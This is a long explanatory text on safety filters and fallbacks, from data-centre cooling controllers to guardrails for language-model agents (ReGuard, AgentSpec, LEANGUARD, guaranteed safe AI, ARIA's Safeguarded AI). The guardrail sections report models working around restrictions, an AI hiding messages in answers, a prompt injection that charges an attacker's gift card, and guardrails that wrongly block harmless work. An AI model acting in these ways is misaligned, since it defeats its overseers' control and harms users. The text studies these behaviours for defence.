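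*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the cooling software worked. Every five minutes, it collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software discarded actions in which it had low confidence and any that broke limits set by the operators. It then sent the chosen action to the data centre, where the local control system checked the action again against its own limits.

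If the software violated a limit, the system switched automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also take over at any time, which returned the plant to its conventional rules. Those rules were a particularly good fallback because they were the industry's normal practice.

The improvement over past performance grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent after nine months, which Gamble and Gao attribute to having more data. In the terms used earlier, much of the initial shortfall was therefore a learning loss. Gamble and Gao also restricted the controller to a narrower operating range for safety, which they called a "risk/reward trade off" in energy savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

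They didn't say how much the narrower range reduced performance. The gap between the 30 and 40 per cent figures doesn't measure it, because 30 is an average and 40 is a maximum. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised the 40 per cent claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

It is also disputed whether the controller used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count it as a confirmed case, because it may have been a predictive controller. However, Google and DeepMind researchers later described the controller's core algorithm as similar to the reinforcement learning method they used in commercial buildings.

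### Learning on real cooling plants

That later work, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), gives a much more detailed account of the restrictions. The team worked with the building-systems company Trane to test a learned controller at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The controller read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run.

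There were 59 limits on the settings, which the software could enforce exactly, and 24 on later measurements, which it had to predict. Ten neural networks made each prediction, and an action passed if

average prediction + disagreement between the networks ≤ limit,

where disagreement means the standard deviation of their predictions. With a water temperature limit of 45°F, an average prediction of 44.2°F passes if the disagreement is 0.5°F but fails if it is 1°F. The agent therefore had to stay farther from the limit where it knew less. This isn't a verified safe region, since the check is only as good as the predictions.

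The agent kept learning on the real plant. About 5 per cent of the time it tried an action that looked promising but uncertain, and the developers retrained the networks every day. If no action passed the checks, or the agent exceeded a limit by too much, the conventional controller took over.

Luo and colleagues alternated the two controllers daily for three months at each site and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, and it violated the limits about as often as the conventional controller did. It saved the least energy in hot weather with high demand, when the equipment was running near capacity and the controller had fewer options to choose from.

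Sometimes the limits contradicted each other and left no permitted action. In other cases, they prevented the learned controller from taking actions that it would otherwise have chosen and that the conventional controller did take. This is direct evidence from a working plant that an undersized region causes losses. The researchers worked with Trane to relax the limits, but they didn't measure how much energy the overly strict limits had wasted.

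The limits also made the computation easier by reducing the number of combinations of settings to consider from about 10 million, even on a coarse scale, to about 100,000. The controller had only a minute to decide, so searching a much larger set could have been too slow.

Enforcing a limit also depends on using the right sensor and on that sensor being accurate. In one case, a 45°F limit applied to the main sensor, but a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45°F and saved energy without breaking the limit. If the main sensor had been the faulty one, the water would have been too warm.

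### Meta and a data centre in China

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a more cautious approach, in which Meta trained its policy in a physics simulator because learning on the live plant might overheat the servers. The policy controls only the amount of air the fans supply. In a pilot that began in 2021, it reduced fan energy by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent on average, and temperatures stayed within specification. Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centres in 2024.

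Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller entirely on past records from a commercial data centre in China. The reward penalised high temperatures, and the controller sent its commands directly to the cooling units. It ran for more than 2,000 hours in 2024 without violating a safety limit.

At first the operator let it control only four of the 10 or 11 cooling units in each room, then added more as confidence grew. The table shows how much less energy the units used, relative to the servers, than under conventional control.

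| Units under learned control | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15–18% | 14% |
| 6 | 16% | 16% |
| All | 21% | 20% |

In Room B, limiting the controller to four units therefore lost about 6 of the 20 percentage points of savings. The tests took place in different months, so some of the difference may have other causes, but in a separate series of three-hour tests, savings also tended to rise with the number of units.

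One explanation is that a fan's power use is proportional to the cube of its speed. Suppose the total airflow from ten identical fans can be cut by 10 per cent. Slowing all ten by 10 per cent saves 27 per cent of their energy. If the controller may slow only four, each has to slow by 25 per cent, and the total saving is 23 per cent.

Zhan and colleagues also varied the penalty for high temperatures in a small test room with 22 servers. Multiplying the penalty by ten increased relative energy use by about 4 per cent when the servers were lightly loaded but reduced it by about 3 per cent when they were busy. Each result came from a single six-hour run, so these differences could easily be noise. Temperatures stayed below the limit at every setting, which suggests that the original penalty was strong enough.

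Learned cooling is still far from routine. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes deep reinforcement learning in full-scale data centres as in its early stages, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments. That review also cites a method that corrects unsafe actions after the agent proposes them. This method led to far fewer temperature violations than one that only adjusted the reward, and still saved substantial power.

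The savings reported by different companies are hard to compare. Meta's 20 per cent saving is for fans, while Luo and colleagues measured whole chiller plants. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures may be of little use for estimating what another operator could save.

### Why a good fallback matters more than a small state space

| System | Variables | Model | Fallback | Price of caution |
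|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | At least 12, plus a terrain map | Tested in over 2,000 recoveries | Roll upright and pull up | Needless activations |
| X-62A | At least 24 for two aircraft | Aircraft well understood, opponent less predictable | Safety pilot | Not public |
| Google, 2018 | Thousands of sensors | Neural networks | Conventional rules | Some savings, amount not stated |
| Trane buildings | 50 measurements, 12 settings | Neural networks trained on plant data | Conventional controller | Useful actions blocked, energy cost not measured |
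| Data centre in China | About 80 measurements, up to 22 settings | Learned from 15 to 20 months of records | Conventional control | About 6 percentage points in Room B |

All of these systems have more than six variables, the most that a reachability grid can handle. Auto GCAS avoids the problem by predicting one simple manoeuvre from the aircraft's present state. The cooling controllers have even more variables, and none of their developers reports a verified region. These controllers rely on predictions or training, and on a plant that changes slowly enough to be controlled every few minutes.

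A good fallback also reduces the performance lost to caution. If a cooling controller saves 13 per cent compared with the conventional one, and hands over to it for a twentieth of the time, the average saving falls only to about 12.4 per cent. A robot whose fallback is to stand still in a crowd does no useful work until it can move again. An unnecessary pull-up lasts only seconds, but it can ruin the manoeuvre that the pilot was flying.

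The most direct way to measure how much performance safety limits sacrifice would be to run the same learned controller under tight and loose limits on alternate days. Luo and colleagues used alternate days to compare two different controllers. Cooling plants are well suited to this experiment because they produce an energy reading every few minutes and the looser limits can still be safe. On a fighter aircraft, looser limits would reduce the margin that protects the pilot.

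## Safe regions for software and language-model agents

The cooling controllers worked with a fixed list of measurements and settings, and most of their limits were numbers such as temperatures. A language-model agent has no such list because it acts by writing messages, changing files and calling tools, which are programs that can make a payment, search a database or run code. It is built on a large language model, a neural network trained to produce text. A safety filter for this agent still needs a state, a failure set, a prediction of each action's effects, and a fallback policy, but engineers must first define them.

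### What replaces position and speed

The full state would include every file the agent can change, the accounts it can pay from, the messages it has sent, and what their readers now believe. Engineers need only the part that bears on the failure they want to prevent. For an agent that issues refunds for a shop, the day's running total may be enough. If the failure set is every total above £2,000, the filter allows a refund whenever the new total would be at most £2,000. This check is even simpler than the one for the braking vehicle, because the total stops rising as soon as refunds stop.

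Many harms are much harder to define. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on the reader's circumstances and many other facts, so a robust definition would need a very detailed model of the world. Engineers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then they would have to establish what a neural network believes.

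Consequences are also hard to predict. The laws of motion give the vehicle's next position, but no comparable law gives the result of deleting a folder. The deletion may stop next Friday's payroll if the payroll software uses that folder, or it may be harmless. The agent also has far more actions to choose from than a vehicle. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments, it can write 10¹⁰⁰ different commands that are 20 vocabulary items long, although most are gibberish.

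### When refusing is dangerous

Guardrails for language models usually classify text as acceptable or unacceptable and block the unacceptable text. *From Refusal to Recovery*, a paper by Pandya, Bland and colleagues for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, argues that blocking can itself cause harm. If an agent steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed refuses to answer, the car crashes. Refusal is a fallback policy that prevents harm only in states where doing nothing is safe.

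They therefore treat the guardrail as a safety filter and define failure by outcomes instead of wording. For a shopping assistant, the margin is the user's budget minus the total in the cart. In one of their simulated runs, an unguarded agent had a budget of $50, a cart worth $469.89, and time to remove five of its seven items. It first removed the items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. The four that remained cost $209.99, $101.99, $34.00 and $16.99, so removing the two most expensive would still have left $50.99 in the cart, 99 cents over budget. The third removal had made failure unavoidable with two removals still to go. When a guardrail judges each action separately, there is no reason for it to block the removal of a cheap item from an over-budget cart.

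Their filter, ReGuard, is a small language model that learns a function Q(z, a) by trial and error in a simulator. Here z is the network's internal code for the text it has read, and Q estimates the smallest margin the system will have if the agent takes action a and then acts as safely as possible. Training uses the rule

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s′) + γ · min{ ℓ(s′), max Q(z′, a′) },

where ℓ(s′) is the margin in the next state, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ is a discount factor that makes the repeated calculation settle. This is the backward recursion of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability without a disturbance. The filter is a switch that lets the agent's action through if Q is positive and otherwise substitutes one with a high Q.

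In the main test, controllers could only steer a vehicle, which moved at constant speed between obstacles. They received the scene as text, which the model turned into about 379,000 numbers, although three variables describe the vehicle. The table shows how often different controllers reached the goal when they chose every action themselves.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
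| Safety policy given the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's one-step judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard's monitor correctly classified 99 per cent of the actions from which its recovery policy would succeed, but only 56 per cent of those from which the policy would fail. The filter therefore doesn't meet the soundness condition that guarantees safety, so its results are measured success rates rather than guarantees.

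Pandya and colleagues also added ReGuard to three other language models that steered the vehicle, and each succeeded more often with it than with any competing guardrail. A version of LlamaGuard, a widely used text classifier that they retrained for this task, had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused. Its success rate was no higher than the unguarded agents'. Adding a recovery policy helped little because the classifier had learned to detect only collisions on the next step, so it intervened too late.

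In the shopping task, ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget. GPT-4o did equally well without special training, while three smaller models kept four or five within budget. In a third task, the agent could only advise a simulated driver. ReGuard reduced the failure rate from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent with an ordinary driver, and from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent with one who followed only advice that sounded urgent. The researchers supplied the correct manoeuvre, so this tested whether ReGuard could persuade the driver rather than whether it knew what to do.

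The method needs a simulator that reports real outcomes, and few office tasks have one. Pandya and colleagues also train each filter for one fixed definition of failure, so a user with a different idea of harm would need a new filter.

### Rules between the agent and its tools

Developers often state limits in the model's instructions, such as a ban on deleting files without asking. The model then both proposes the action and decides whether the ban applies. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping. A limit that exists only as an instruction therefore can't serve as a safety filter. Enforcing it requires a separate program that intercepts every tool call and that the agent can't modify. Because training can teach an agent to avoid its overseer, any way around that program is also a hazard.

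*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. For example, a rule can run before every bank transfer, check whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and if so ask the user to confirm. Other enforcements stop the task, carry out a predefined action or make the model reconsider. One rule for a household robot runs before the robot pours anything and stops it unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as a houseplant.

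Without rules, the robot agent carried out 79 per cent of the instructions that involved breaking or dropping things. With rules, it carried out none of these, and none in the nine other hazard categories. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test, so the result doesn't show how well the rules would work against a hazard that nobody had described. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, they caught 87 per cent of risky programs and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

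In *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025), a language model extracts rules from long policy documents and translates them into logic. The system then groups the rules by the actions they concern. Before an action, it checks the relevant conditions and calculates a weighted score for how well the situation fits the rules with the action and without it. The action passes if it doesn't lower the score by more than a chosen tolerance. Chen and colleagues modelled this condition on barrier functions.

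On recorded runs of web agents, ShieldAgent wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent of the safe runs and identified 90.1 per cent of the violated rules. When it supervised an agent working on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the share of successful tasks that complied with policy rose from 22.8 to 50.7 per cent.

A learned checker can misjudge a call. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, instead write the policy in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. A call passes only if

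- at least one permission covers it;
- every requirement that applies is met;
- no prohibition applies;
- none of the checks fails because of missing or faulty data.

Rules can depend on earlier events, so an agent may be required to look up a booking before cancelling it. In one example, a tool's output contains a hidden instruction for a shop's agent to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card. LEANGUARD blocks the call because the customer hasn't confirmed the charge and the card isn't on the account. The agent can't bypass the block by claiming that the customer agreed, because the evidence comes from the shop's own records.

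Sankar and colleagues proved that the program allows a call only if the policy, read as a set of logical formulas, permits it. So the agent can't do anything the policy forbids, as long as every consequential call goes through the program and the records are accurate. The proof doesn't show that the policy is adequate. In tests with five language models on customer-service tasks, unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden changes and guarded ones made none. But another language model, acting as a judge, found breaches of the benchmark's broader written policy in 5.6 per cent of guarded runs and 9.7 per cent of unguarded ones.

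The program can also search for a permitted call close to the blocked one, much as a barrier-function filter picks the nearest safe action. If an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100 and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the search can return a call that spends 40. It found a permitted alternative for 88 of 252 recorded calls that LEANGUARD had blocked because of the values in them, typically in two milliseconds. The search isn't yet connected to running agents.

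### How much harmless work the rules block

Several of these studies measured how often agents completed harmless tasks with and without the guardrail. *SkillGuard* (2026) describes a system that blocks anything an agent's add-on skills haven't declared in advance.

| Guardrail | Harmless tasks | Completed without it | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Household robot | 58.6% | 54.3% |
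| SkillGuard | Add-on skills, 124 runs | 87.1% | 80.6% |
| LEANGUARD, refusal only | Customer service | 72.7% | 68.9% |
| LEANGUARD, refusal with reasons | Customer service | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| LEANGUARD, read-only access | Seven application areas | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The loss is usually a few percentage points, and telling the agent which rule it broke helps it recover. Sankar and colleagues found no significant loss when the agent received reasons. In the last row, the agent was not allowed to change anything, so it failed most tasks that required a change. The same restriction cut the success of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent. In telecommunications, where the harmless tasks required only read access, the agents completed as many as before. As with a certified region, the loss depends on whether the limits allow the useful work.

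Small error rates add up over a long task. If a guardrail wrongly blocked 1 per cent of harmless calls, independently of one another, a task of 22 calls would have a 20 per cent chance of at least one wrong block. The coding tasks in *AgentGuard* (2026) average about that length. Its guardrail made 129 of 300 runs safer, and in 100 of those 129 the agent still finished all the harmless work. In 55 of the 300 runs, the agent left some harmless work undone. *AgentGuard* identifies continuing safely after a block as the main remaining problem, which a guardrail without a recovery policy leaves to the agent.

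Many errors come from judging a call by the tool it uses. *StepGuard* (2026), which trains a model to judge individual steps, examined 307 false alarms and found that 43.6 per cent were harmless uses of sensitive tools. In another 25.7 per cent, the agent had met something suspicious and handled it safely.

### Limiting actions or limiting outcomes

Most of these rules are permission limits, which restrict what the agent may do at a given moment, whereas a safe region restricts the situations it may bring about. For example, if the shop's agent may issue refunds of up to £50 each, a thousand permitted refunds could cost £50,000. A £2,000 limit on the running total would cap the loss at that amount, however many refunds the agent issued.

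Permission limits can also be too strict and still miss harmful actions. A ban on deleting files blocks useful tidying, but it may let the agent overwrite a file with a blank page. A safe region could instead require that every file can be restored from a backup the agent can't reach. Restoring the backup is then the fallback policy, and the agent may delete files freely as long as the backup is current. Sending an email or leaking a password has no such fallback, so a filter has to stop those actions beforehand.

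Some permission limits do bound outcomes, because no sequence of permitted actions leads to failure. An agent that can only read a customer database can't corrupt it. If it can also send messages, it can leak the contents, so engineers have to check combinations of permissions. Rules that depend on the agent's history, like some of LEANGUARD's, come closer to defining a safe region, because they treat past actions as part of the state.

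This approach fails for tools whose effects the engineers can't describe, such as a shell command, which can run almost any program. LEANGUARD blocks such tools outright, and they accounted for 13 per cent of the calls it stopped in the attack tests. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that without a model of the world, engineers can verify only which outputs follow which inputs, not what those outputs cause.

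### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues propose building AI systems around such a model, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. For the vehicle approaching a wall, the three parts are the equations of motion, the rule against touching the wall and the stopping-distance calculation. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using the same structure for much more capable systems.

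The world model and the specification can each be more or less rigorous. A weak world model is a learned simulator that nobody can inspect. Stronger ones have been audited by experts or proved to follow from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the impressions of human judges to a complete formal account of everything people want, which nobody knows how to write.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the guarantee can include the model's uncertainty, in reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, that is about 90 per cent over 100 steps, but the bound weakens as n grows, so long tasks need extremely accurate models. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans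 must predict the world well, which suggests that accurate models are possible. People might still be unable to understand such a model, and they acknowledge that accuracy may conflict with interpretability, particularly in models of human behaviour.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be vague and still useful, as long as it is never wrong. If damage starts at 60 degrees, the model need only state that the temperature will stay below 50. Similarly, one could show that a virus can't infect people by showing that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell, without simulating a whole body. But this test would also reject some useful gene therapies, so the vagueness reduces capability, just as wide bounds on a vehicle's brakes do.

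Critics have also said that nobody can prove a failure rate of zero for a complex system in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification may allow a small probability of harm. Proving things about a large neural network remains impractical, but Steve Omohundro, another co-author, says the approach doesn't require it. The AI submits a proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification, and a simple program called a gatekeeper checks the proof. His example, a DNA synthesis machine that makes only sequences on an approved list, is a permission limit, so its safety depends on what the list allows.

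An AI might also hide a message or a harmful side effect in a correct answer. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information. Few practical tasks have a single correct answer, though. For the others, she suggests limiting the AI's freedom to choose among correct answers.

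The hardest objection concerns scope. Ammann agrees that natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety, which rules out chatbots. She says the approach suits problems that don't depend on what individual people do, and recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and critical software. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* is one of the critiques she answers, is frustrated that advocates use closed, well-understood domains to show that the method is feasible but cite the risks of general AI to show that it is important. He also asked for a working demonstration. Ammann answers that securing critical systems would limit the damage a dangerous AI could do, even if nobody can verify the AI itself.

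### What became of Safeguarded AI

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. Ammann explains in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that it originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

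In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have given one organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning. Dalrymple said in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. The money went to open-source tools that let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

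ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, although existing projects, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continued. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million and cover subjects including containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. Ammann now directs the programme, which is due to end in late 2027.

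Software is a favourable place to start because a program's rules are written down, so a model of it can be almost exact. An earlier American programme showed that verified components, including the core of an operating system, could withstand sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. The work was slow and expensive, but AI that writes proofs could make it much cheaper. Ammann expects the remaining trust to rest on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. Possible later applications of the programme include controllers with a monitor and a verified backup.

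### Adjustable limits and limited abilities

People may still be able to supervise the limits on an agent's actions when nobody can write a reliable world model. *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) starts from the problem that automation loses its speed advantage if a person must approve every decision. Stock exchanges instead use circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too far. A circuit breaker needs no model of the market, but it gives much weaker protection than a proven safe distance between cars.

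Manheim proposes an approach in between, where software watches for changes in conditions and people adjust the limits at their own pace. His example is a program that bans accounts for spreading automated propaganda and learns from the messages it processes. An attacker could feed it misleading examples until it bans innocent users. If other software detects a sudden change in the pattern of messages, the program can stop running, or ignore the new data, until someone has reviewed the data. Similarly, a shop could cut its agent's daily refund limit from £2,000 to £200 when refunds look unusual, and restore it after a check.

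An outside body, such as a regulator, could also set the limits. The detection software may miss a gradual change, and harm can occur before anyone reacts. Manheim knew of no system of this kind in 2018 and presented the idea as a stopgap that would make systems somewhat safer without proving them safe.

Bounded AI is a proposal to limit an agent's abilities as well as its actions. It aims for a system that is capable enough to be valuable in one domain but not to cause a catastrophe, and that people can reliably interrupt. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has been very useful to biologists but cannot deceive anyone or break into a computer. Developers might also train a model for drug research without teaching it about politics or society.

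In theory, a sound filter protects equally well whatever the agent's abilities. Real filters have gaps, and a more capable agent is more likely to find them, so limiting its abilities gives some protection against mistakes in the filter. But the same ability is often both useful and dangerous. An agent that can find security flaws to repair them could use the same ability to attack. Advocates of Bounded AI would therefore keep it out of domains where the possible damage is large and poorly understood, including much of AI safety research.

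They also have to persuade developers to accept the limits while competitors build general systems. They argued partly from the uneven abilities of early-2025 models, which are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Extending a system's abilities is also harder than extending the region in which it may act. Engineers can give a filtered general agent a new task by certifying more states or granting another permission, but they have to retrain a system that never learned the necessary skills.
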